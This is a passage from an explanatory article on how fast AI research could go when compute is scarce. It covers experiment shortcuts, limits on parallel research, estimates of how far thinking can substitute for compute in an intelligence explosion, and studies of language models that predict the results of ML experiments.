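| 5 | 1 | from day 8 to day 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | | | 48 | 20 |

With successive halving, the team knows the winner after 12 days and has the finished model after 20, whereas completing all 16 runs would take 64 days. If the team had enough chips to run all 16 at once, completing them would take 16 days, and successive halving would identify the winner on day 8. When chips are plentiful, the method therefore saves a lot of computation but much less time.

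Comparing options partway through a run fails when one that starts slowly would have finished best. This happens easily with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, and the loss then drops. An option that keeps the rate high for longer therefore looks worse halfway through than it will at the end. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the learning rate constant and testing a running average of the model's parameters. This worked about as well as the usual schedules and let them extend a run without fixing its length in advance.

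### Restarting from a saved checkpoint

Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. To test a change that only matters late in a run, a researcher can load a checkpoint, continue training once with the change and once without it, and compare the two branches after a short stretch. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) uses this method to find the critical batch size. Several branches start from the same checkpoint with different batch sizes, and after a fixed number of tokens the researchers choose the largest batch whose loss has caught up with the others. Dang and colleagues used branches to study a sixteenfold increase in batch size and looked at the next 8% of training, which would be 2.4 days of a 30-day run.

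The method assumes that a branch that is ahead or level after the short stretch will stay there. Dang and colleagues avoided relying on this by limiting their conclusions to the short-term loss. Restarting also doesn't work for changes that affect the model from the start, because a model with a different structure can't simply load the old parameters. Restarting is better suited to later stages of training, as in the padded-answers project from the first section, which began with a finished language model.

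### Smaller models as stand-ins

The most common shortcut is to run the experiment on a small model and assume the result holds for a larger one. *DataDecide* is a careful test of that assumption for one decision, the choice of training data. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better billion-parameter model, based on ten multiple-choice tests.

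Predictions from models with 150 million parameters were correct for about 80% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of training tokens grew in proportion to model size, so a 150-million-parameter run needs only about 2% of the larger run's computation and would finish roughly 40 times sooner on the same chips. The time saved justifies the risk of error for a single choice, but if a project makes five such choices in a row and the errors are independent, all five will be right only about a third of the time.

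The reliability of a small run depends on what it measures. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, runs with small models could predict which dataset was better using a hundred-thousandth of the final model's computation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than chance until the experiment was as large as the final model. Recording how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, rather than only whether its first choice was correct, improved predictions. With this measure, five well-known benchmarks became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the computation. Unfinished runs predicted as well as finished ones that used the same amount of computation, which supports stopping runs early.

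Researchers can also train several small models and extrapolate to larger ones. They fit a scaling law, for instance *L*(*C*) = *A*/*C*^α + *E*, where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computation, and *A*, α and *E* are constants to estimate. A second curve converts the loss into a test score. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method. With the same amount of computation, none chose datasets better than simply ranking them by their results at one model size. The largest models in the study were small by current standards, so the results don't show how well either method works for the models that leading companies train.

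A small run can mislead simply because its settings don't suit the large model. A method called maximal update parameterization adjusts the initial parameters and the learning rate to the width of each layer, so that the best settings for a narrow model stay close to the best for a wide one. Researchers can then tune the narrow model and copy its settings to the wide one. The method doesn't cover everything that changes in a larger run, and batch size is a common exception. Dang and colleagues tested 216 rules for carrying the settings of the Muon optimizer over to larger batches in language modelling. The two rules they derived from theory did worse than leaving the settings unchanged once batches reached a million tokens. The rule that worked best for language models gave no benefit in image classification.

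Some improvements barely show in small models. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested major innovations from that period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they eventually explained came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. A researcher who compared the two at one small size would have badly underestimated the transformer.

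Gundlach and colleagues found this without a huge run, however, by training both types of network at several sizes and seeing that the transformer improved faster as computation increased. Runs at a single small size may be enough to choose between datasets, but testing a new architecture requires runs at several sizes, and the longest of them determines the wait.

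## Whether more researchers and more chips can make up for waiting

A company that can't shorten a training run can still start more runs at once. Fast agents make this more attractive, because they can prepare hundreds of experiments in the time a person needs for one. Whether this finishes a project sooner depends on how many of the experiments must wait for results from others.

### One large round or several small ones

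Suppose a team has ten ideas for solving a problem, each with a 20% chance of working, and each takes a week to test. If the team tests all ten at once, it has an 89% chance of a solution after one week. If it tests one per week and stops at the first success, it has the same chance within ten weeks but runs only 4.5 tests on average. Two rounds of five take at most two weeks and need 6.6 tests on average, so adding a second round achieves about 60% of the possible reduction in tests. The economist Scherer found a similar pattern for profits in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. Mixing parallel and successive trials is more profitable than using only one of them, but going beyond two successive rounds makes little difference.

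Extra chips are a poor replacement for extra rounds of experiments when each round builds on the best result so far, as in much research, instead of testing independent ideas. Suppose every experiment tries a random change to a model, and the benefits of the changes follow a bell curve. The best of 1,000 changes will be about 3.2 standard deviations better than the average one. With ten times as many chips, the team could test 10,000 changes, but the best would still be only about 3.9 standard deviations above average. If the team instead splits the original 1,000 experiments into ten rounds of 100 and starts each round from the previous winner, the gains add up to about 25 standard deviations. This is an idealised case, since real improvements often overlap or cancel out.

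A single large round does better if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. One participant in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought that many research ideas are mediocre and a few matter a great deal. Two participants thought AI systems would have little trouble producing ideas but much more trouble telling good ones from bad. If they are right, a company that adds agents without adding chips will mostly get a longer list of untested ideas.

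### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

Economists' models of research usually allow for duplicated effort but not for a point at which extra researchers stop helping. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, uses this formula:

growth rate of technology = *c* · *S*^λ · *A*^(−β)

*S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology and *c* is a constant. λ is below 1 because researchers get in each other's way, and β is positive because ideas get harder to find. With λ = 0.75, the value used there, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and multiplying it by a million makes progress about 32,000 times as fast. A note in the same work suggests that researchers might parallelize the easiest tasks first, so each further task would be harder to parallelize.

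Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the unlimited version is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. He therefore proposes a ceiling:

effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, what parallelization technology can absorb)

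Parallelization technology is anything that helps researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results. An accurate factory simulator would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. So would Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. If a company's tools let at most 10,000 researchers work usefully in parallel, a million researchers will achieve no more than 10,000 would. Better tools raise that number, but developing them is also research and is subject to the same limits.

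Trammell sees two reasons for a ceiling in AI research. One is the serial depth of experiments, meaning the calculations that must run in order. Only better technology, such as faster chips, can speed these up. The other is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. AI agents may be much better at this than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a lot, but only once, and a growing population of agents could then reach the new ceiling too.

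The ceiling matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and progress accelerates without more chips. If better software halves the computation an agent needs, the same chips can run twice as many agents. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to population growth. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), once AI does all of the research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would make the automated workforce 100 times as large. In the usual models, such growth leads to an explosion if it outweighs the rising difficulty of new ideas. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

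- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

The formula above gives rough thresholds. If λ is 0.75, β is 0.5 (an invented value) and the number of agents doubles whenever the software becomes twice as good, the extra agents multiply research effort by 1.68, while harder ideas slow progress by a factor of 1.41. The growth rate therefore rises by 19% with each doubling. If the company can use only 1.74 times as many agents per doubling, the growth rate rises by 7%. At 1.59 times it stays the same, and below that it falls. In this example, a modest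 difference in how quickly coordination improves determines whether there is an explosion.

Nobody has measured that difference for AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined task, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much the tools raise the number of useful agents. In the paper behind the article, he also proposes studying the history of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train such a model as quickly as possible. People could have found the winning improvements all at the same time if they work independently, but probably had to find them in sequence if they only work in combination. Both tests would be more informative about coordination than about long experiments, because a speedrun takes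 minutes and many research runs take days.

Trammell doesn't claim that the ceiling will prevent an explosion, or even delay one. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. He also names ways to speed up research without adding more researchers. Agents could develop better judgement, and companies could make them think less alike than today's copies do. In his example, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

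A commentator who recommended the work accepted only Davidson's criticisms of using the model to predict when powerful AI will arrive, and thought they didn't affect what it implies about the speed of progress after that. Davidson had already considered his own version of a serial limit in 2025, in which progress rises almost in proportion to research effort at first, and then additional effort adds less and less. He didn't believe it, partly because the same formula implies that other sciences should have stopped gaining from more research at some point, which has never happened. This objection is weaker against Trammell's version, in which the ceiling rises as technology improves. A science could keep growing for centuries if its ceiling rose at least as fast as its workforce.

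### Whether thinking can replace experiment compute

Even perfectly coordinated agents need chips for their experiments. They might manage with fewer by thinking harder about which experiments to run, and the elasticity of substitution measures how far this can go. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson discusses a standard formula for combining two inputs:

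*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is the amount of thinking and α is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is above 1, compute and thinking are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the pace of progress.

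If ρ is negative, compute stays at 1 and both inputs have equal weight, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as the amount of thinking grows, and *Y* approaches a limit of (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). An elasticity of 0.67 means that ρ is −0.5, so progress can become at most 2² = 4 times as fast. An elasticity of 0.83 means that ρ is −0.2, so the limit is 2⁵ = 32 times. The table also gives the speed with 900 times as much thinking, the amount that Forethought's interviewers asked researchers to imagine.

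| Elasticity σ | ρ | Speed with 900 times as much thinking | Speed with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | No limit |

The row for 0.50 uses the same harmonic average as Jones, but without his option of moving money between inputs. The weights matter as much as the elasticity. If compute had a weight of a quarter instead of a half, the limit at an elasticity of 0.67 would be 16 rather than 4.

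Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ in other industries ranged from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies limits from about 2 to about 100. Researchers at Epoch AI cited Oberfield and Raval (2014), who put the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. The Epoch researchers argued that a software explosion with that elasticity would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, had assumed an elasticity of 1 and concluded that the feedback from better AI could outweigh diminishing returns. Much of the disagreement is therefore about this elasticity, which neither side had measured in AI research.

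### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company buys compute and labour in the cheapest combination for the research it wants to do. It follows that

ln(*K*/*H*) = σ · ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company buys more of it per employee. The more easily compute can replace people, the larger this shift will be, so its size reveals σ.

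Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 with this equation. At that value, a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to wages goes with a 380-fold rise in compute per employee. Thinking and compute would be easy to substitute for each other, and a software explosion would be possible if returns to research were high enough.

But the price of a calculation may be the wrong price. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, an experiment gets more expensive as those runs grow, even though chips get cheaper. Suppose a company's research compute grows 100-fold while its largest training run grows 1,000-fold. It has far more compute than before but can run only a tenth as many experiments of that relative size. So Whitfill and Wu tried a second version of the model, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments:

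*E* = *x* · (research compute / training compute)

The factor *x* allows for learning from smaller runs. If experiments a thousandth of the full size are informative enough, *x* is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, the inputs are perfect complements, and extra thinking adds nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

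In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute is the input, its price was falling, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending still rose, as happens with substitutes. If near-frontier experiments are the input, their price was rising, and companies spent more on them because they couldn't do without them, as happens with complements.

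Measurement error is unlikely to explain the gap. When Whitfill and Wu included their uncertainty about the data, the standard errors were 0.66 and 0.42. Even if each estimate is moved two standard errors closer to the other, σ is still above 1.2 in one version and below 0.8 in the other. Whitfill and Wu give an argument for each version. The simple version has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer.

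The data are weak for both. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. One critic calculated that their method implied about $30 million of research compute for OpenAI over two years, when the company had spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. An error of that size doesn't bias σ if it is unrelated to wages and chip prices, but nobody knows whether it is.

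The fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the second version, because it means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. If researchers and chips were perfect complements, a company in that position would have had no reason to hire, yet OpenAI and Anthropic grew very quickly. The result is better evidence that the size of experiments matters than that σ is zero. It also makes *x* the important unknown, because the number of useful experiments can rise without more chips if agents learn to draw reliable conclusions from smaller and smaller runs.

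### Davidson's case against a low limit

Davidson doesn't think estimates from manufacturing are a good guide. They come from periods in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while a software explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also usually measure what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods, an elasticity of about 1 fits economic growth well. He cites the economist Chad Jones's suggestion that firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast agents could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. This is plausible for planning and coding, but if the agents have to test new methods on long training runs, reorganising will take at least as long as those runs.

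The manufacturing estimates also cover only the number of workers, not how clever or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times. Those are guesses, but if the speedup were limited to 4 or 6 times, researchers better than the best current employees could add almost nothing.

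His most important point about experiments is that better software makes them cheaper. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, as well as twice as many agents. In Whitfill and Wu's model, research effort *F* doubles if both inputs double, whatever the elasticity is. So if software quality *A* multiplies both,

*F*(*AK*, *AL*) = *A* · *F*(*K*, *L*)

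and neither input falls behind. A software explosion would then be possible even with σ below 1, if the returns to research are high enough for both inputs. The argument fails if experiments have to keep up with the frontier. More efficient software then also lets a company train a more capable final model, and an experiment near that new frontier takes just as large a share of its chips as before.

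Davidson gives two answers. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments instead of running near-frontier ones. Second, training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the previous ten years, which reduced the number of possible near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress hadn't slowed. This history is good evidence against a strict limit but weaker evidence against a looser one, because the number of researchers rose over the same period and may have made up for the drop in experiments.

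He also rejects the estimates because of what they imply. When he considered what unlimited, extremely capable agents could do with today's chips, he found a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Such agents could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, optimise all of the software and invent new approaches. Some of these routes, such as better software around an existing model, need little experiment compute, and progress might continue even if only one route still worked. So he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, although he bases this mostly on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers.

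Davidson expects the exact value within that range to matter little at first. But by his formula, the difference is already threefold by the end of what he counts as the early stages, when 1,000 times as much thinking makes progress 10 times as fast with ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast with ρ = 0. With 100,000 times as much thinking, progress is 20 times as fast with ρ = −0.2 and 316 times as fast with ρ = 0. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, defining one as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

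### Three imaginary companies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, approached the same question without a formula. He compared three companies with the same total computation, measured in years of running time on an H100, a widely used AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
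| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading company that hired quickly | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose 200,000 agents think 50 times as fast as people and work for one calendar year. Greenblatt guessed that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. He argued that if less and slower labour reduces progress that much, more and faster labour should increase it by a similar amount. His best guess was that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Expecting a much smaller gain would require a reason why extra thinking stops being useful at almost exactly the level of today's researchers. Aliens who thought 50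 times more slowly could make the same mistake by assuming that extra thinking stops being useful at their own level.

Several commenters pointed out that SlowCorp would also suffer because large training runs take longer than a week, so it couldn't finish even one. Greenblatt replied that readers should imagine chips that run 50 times faster for SlowCorp and 50 times slower for AutomatedCorp. All three companies can then complete the same number of training runs in a row, which is 52 if each run takes a week of NormalCorp's time. Between one result and the next, SlowCorp's staff have about three hours to think, NormalCorp's have a week and AutomatedCorp's have almost a year. This version of the thought experiment tests how much more thought would improve 52 successive experiments, but not whether the agents could find a way to need fewer experiments or to shorten them.

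Another commenter objected that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and no methods for using them, because today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. In a world that had always had so few researchers, companies would have automated the search for good settings and designed training runs to finish in a day. Such a company would still make slower progress than a normal one, but would do far better than SlowCorp. This weakens the comparison, because part of SlowCorp's disadvantage comes from the sudden change. AutomatedCorp would face a sudden change too, but its staff would have far more time to adapt.

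One commenter raised the problem of coordination, suggesting that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a 10-fold speed-up was more likely than a 20-fold one. Greenblatt answered using a λ of 0.4, the harshest penalty he knew of from the economics literature. Even with that penalty, 50 times as many workers would be worth as much as making the existing ones about 5 times as fast, and the agents would also work 50 times as fast. But in Trammell's model, λ isn't constant, and 200,000 agents might be above the ceiling. Another commenter proposed simulating trees of discoveries. Extra workers hardly help in a deep, narrow tree, where each discovery needs the one before, but a wide tree gives them many paths to explore.

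Greenblatt also argued from history that the elasticity is not low. Over about 13 years, compute for AI experiments had varied by a factor of about 100 million, but research labour by a factor of only 1,000 to 10,000. If the elasticity were low, one of the two should have become nearly useless by now, yet companies spend heavily on both. Davidson found this convincing as an argument about raw compute. It applies less to near-frontier experiments, because their number hasn't changed nearly as much.

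The two then discussed whether a company could stop enlarging its training runs. If it targeted a run of 10²⁵ calculations, every saving in computation would let it run more experiments of the relevant size. Greenblatt estimated that such a target might give up a factor of 1,000 in training compute, or a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. Davidson thought this could be sensible if progress were 100 times faster at the smaller size. But he doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, however many experiments they ran.

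### What five researchers expected

Forethought interviewed five researchers about having 30 fast copies of every colleague, and their overall estimates of the speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times. Their views on individual projects and ways of saving compute differed more than this range shows. The table converts their answers into speed-ups.

| Researcher | One large past project | Overall progress | If experiments had no bugs | If experiments were as small as possible |
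|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 for three years' worth, 3 for thirty | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 | 1.5–2 | More than from removing bugs |
| 3 | 8–11, perhaps far more | 20 | 2–5 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 for three years' worth, 2.5–3.3 for ten | 2–5 | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 for three years' worth, 5–10 for ten | 1.05 | 1.15–1.2 |

The last two columns refer only to the experimental part of a project. They show the widest disagreement, with estimates of the gain from smaller experiments ranging from 5% to tenfold. Researcher 5 was among those who expected the least from smaller experiments, but still thought that ten years' worth of progress might take one or two years.

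Researchers 4 and 5 also disagreed about how the speed-up would change as the amount of progress grew. Researcher 4 expected it to fall from 10 to about 3, while researcher 5 expected it to rise. One interviewee predicted diminishing returns after the easy improvements ran out, unless compute also increased. Another expected a new paradigm comparable to the transformer within 3 to 10 years, which would give the extra researchers new questions to explore.

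If 900 times as much thinking is the only change and both inputs have equal weight, these estimates correspond to elasticities from about 0.4 to 0.93 in the two-input formula. The comparison is rough, because the scenario let compute grow and the formula treats 30 copies at 30 times the speed like 900 copies at normal speed. All the estimates are below the 30-fold speed-up that an elasticity of 1 would give, so all five researchers seem to expect a real compute bottleneck, though they disagree on how severe it is. The elasticity from manufacturing would give a speed-up of between 4 and 5 times. Researchers 1 and 2 expected less than that, researcher 3 expected far more, and researchers 4 and 5 gave answers above and below it.

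Forethought also recorded limits other than the running time of experiments. One interviewee doubted that work would divide neatly among so many copies, since they might create work for each other by reviewing each other's code, as engineers do in growing companies. Another thought that copies sharing the same parameters might avoid two problems that hurt human companies a lot, poor communication and employees who pursue their own aims. Researcher 3 guessed that better allocation of people and chips could speed up a project by 10 to 100 times, but researcher 4 thought it hardly mattered.

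Some work needs little compute for experiments. One researcher's examples were prompting, building the software around a model, and fine-tuning (a short extra round of training for a particular purpose). Companies could produce many more specialised models by fine-tuning, because it depends more on skilled people than on chips. Another researcher suggested having the AI copies work on problems together and training the next model on what they wrote.

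Work that needs data from the physical world would benefit least. Robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors all need measurements that take a long time to collect, no matter how many agents are available. The researcher who raised this point thought the agents would be best used to build laboratories that give faster feedback. Another researcher expected companies to hire out some of their agents and spend the earnings on more chips.

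## Predicting results instead of running experiments

A company with fast agents and too few chips could use the agents' spare time to predict what some experiments would show. In the ten-cycle project above, predicting half of the results instead of running the experiments cut the total from 60.8 days to 40.8, assuming every prediction was right. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how accurate such predictions are and how much an agent gains from them.

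### What goes in and what comes out

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked language models to predict the score a solution would get after one run with a proposed change. Each model received a description of the task, the current solution's full code and score, a description of the change and the code that implements it. In one case, the current solution had an error of 0.432, and an agent proposed adding a second model and averaging the outputs of the two. This reduced the error to 0.361, which the language model had to predict before any training started.

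The question should be worded to prevent hopeful guesses, which are useless for planning. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) instructs the model to predict the median result of one specific run, not the best case. It also tells the model to keep conclusions from similar past experiments apart from reasoning about how the change works.

The form of a forecast determines how an agent can use it. A forecast that picks the better of two ideas, or ranks several, is enough to decide which experiment to run first. This shortens a project if the agent finds a good change in fewer rounds, which lowers *N* in the formula for a project's length. Skipping an experiment altogether lowers *q*, but to do that the agent needs to know how large the gain is likely to be and how often such forecasts are wrong. Stopping a run partway lowers *e*, and in this case the forecaster can also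 use the run's early results.

### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model could predict which of two methods for a given research goal did better on most of a set of benchmarks. The methods and results came from conference papers, and at least one method in every test pair was newer than the model's training data. On 1,585 test pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, even with a program that found and summarised relevant earlier papers. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, it was right 77% of the time.

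The untuned models may have had some skill, although Wen and colleagues describe them as no better than random guessing. The researchers asked every question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the pair as wrong if the two answers disagreed. This scoring could hide skill in models that were sensitive to the order, and tossing a coin for each answer would score only 25%.

For comparison, 25 language researchers judged 45 of the pairs, five to a pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). The sample is small, and the researchers spent only about nine minutes per judgement on other people's ideas. A researcher who has worked on a project for months might predict its next experiment much better.

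Published papers are also an unusual sample, since researchers mostly write up methods that worked. So Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and its baseline. It was right on 21 (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Expert researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The time required explains why such tests are small and why even a mediocre forecast could be valuable.

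*Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*, a study for the 2026 ICLR conference, supports the finding about fine-tuning. It used 11,488 pairs of ideas from PapersWithCode, a site that collected benchmark results. Fine-tuned models with only 8 billion parameters chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the much more capable GPT-5. Models trained to state their reasoning, which people can inspect, were about six points less accurate, at 71.35%. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) also used PapersWithCode data in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, and they warn that the site's records may contain errors. They haven't yet measured how much their forecaster would help in an actual search for ideas.

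### Predicting the size of a gain

Knowing which of two ideas is better doesn't tell an agent whether either is worth running. Bansal and colleagues therefore asked for numerical predictions. They took eight small tasks from past data-science competitions and started each from a solution in the middle of the leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 then proposed and implemented changes. Half of the proposals were meant to improve the score, and half were meant to worsen it while still looking reasonable. After removing failed runs and unusable predictions, Bansal and colleagues had 269 ideas. To combine results across tasks, they divided each change in score by the standard deviation of all the changes on that task.

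Their main measure is R², the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes. It is 1 if all the points lie on a straight line and 0 if the two are unrelated. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Forecaster | R² | Right direction | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
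| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

An agent using Opus 5.5's forecasts to choose which experiments to run should scale them down, because they are too extreme. When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of two standard deviations, the actual gain averages about 1.6. This ratio of actual to predicted change is R² divided by the number in the fourth column. Bansal and colleagues conclude from that column that all the models underestimate large changes, since Opus 5.5 had predicted only about 1.2 standard deviations when an idea changed the score by two. But any forecaster that can't foresee everything will look too cautious about the results that turned out largest. An agent has to decide before it knows the result, so it needs to know how large the actual change tends to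 be for a given prediction.

Accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. In one dog-breed example, GPT-6 Astra proposed holding a classifier's parameters closer to zero as a change that should worsen the score. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would worsen by 1.29 standard deviations, but it improved by 1.00.

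More reasoning helped the three strongest models, raising Opus 5.5 from 0.35 to 0.49. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models favoured their own ideas. When two models implemented the same 66 ideas, 58 gave nearly the same result both times, so it mattered little which model wrote the code. A description of an idea therefore usually contains enough information to predict the outcome in principle.

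It is unclear whether the R² of 0.49 would hold in real research. The test included deliberately bad ideas, which probably made prediction easier, since an agent normally compares ideas that are all meant to help. But each idea was tested only once, so random variation between runs lowers even a perfect forecaster's score. None of the tasks involved training a large language model, and every run was limited to 15 minutes.

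### The √R² rule

Under a simple rule from Bansal and colleagues, the idea with the highest forecast yields, on average, √R² times the gain of the best idea. This fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 (R² = 0.49) and 36% for Kimi K3.

The rule follows from a model in which forecasts and gains both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r* = √R². If an idea's forecast is *z* standard deviations above the average forecast, its expected gain is *r*·*z* standard deviations above the average gain. Let *m* be the average height of the largest of *n* random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations. Then

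gain of the top-ranked idea = *r* · *m*

gain of the best idea = *m*

and the ratio is *r*, however many ideas there are. With 16 ideas, *m* is about 1.77. A forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would choose an idea 1.24 standard deviations above average, while the best is 1.77 above. To find an equally good idea without forecasts, an agent would have to run five or six ideas and keep the best. So the forecast does the work of several experiments, although it saves no time if there are enough chips to run all six at once.

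The rule measures both gains relative to the average idea, which may well make the solution worse. If the average idea lowers the score by half a standard deviation, the top-ranked idea gains 0.74 standard deviations and the best gains 1.27, so the agent gets 58% of the best gain over its current solution. The R² also has to come from ideas like the ones on the list. On dog breeds, Opus 5.5 would get 62% instead of 70%, and GPT-6 Astra would get only about 14% on its worst task. It is also doubtful that the ideas' effects follow a bell curve. If one idea in a thousand is worth more than all the others together, the forecaster has to recognise that idea, and R² across ordinary ideas doesn't measure whether it can.

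### Learning from earlier experiments

The forecasters in Bansal's test had seen no earlier experiments on the task. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how much records of earlier experiments help. They call such a forecaster a research world model, after the models robots use to predict the consequences of their actions. Their 2,653 records come from nine research settings, including the training of small language models, reinforcement learning on code and faster inference.

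Claude Opus 5 predicted the gains from changes whose results it had not seen. Without records of past experiments, the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains averaged 0.51 over five settings. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 a random one.) With records from the same setting in the prompt, the average rose to 0.77. Records from other settings also helped. For five settings that train small language models, records from the other four raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73.

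In the setting Wang and colleagues used to compare forecasters, access to records of past experiments mattered more than the choice of model or the amount of reasoning. The weakest of 13 language models did slightly better with records than the strongest did without them. Opus 5 scored 0.89 with records and little reasoning, but only 0.65 with maximum reasoning and no records. A company's archive of old experiments, including the failures, could therefore give it an advantage in research.

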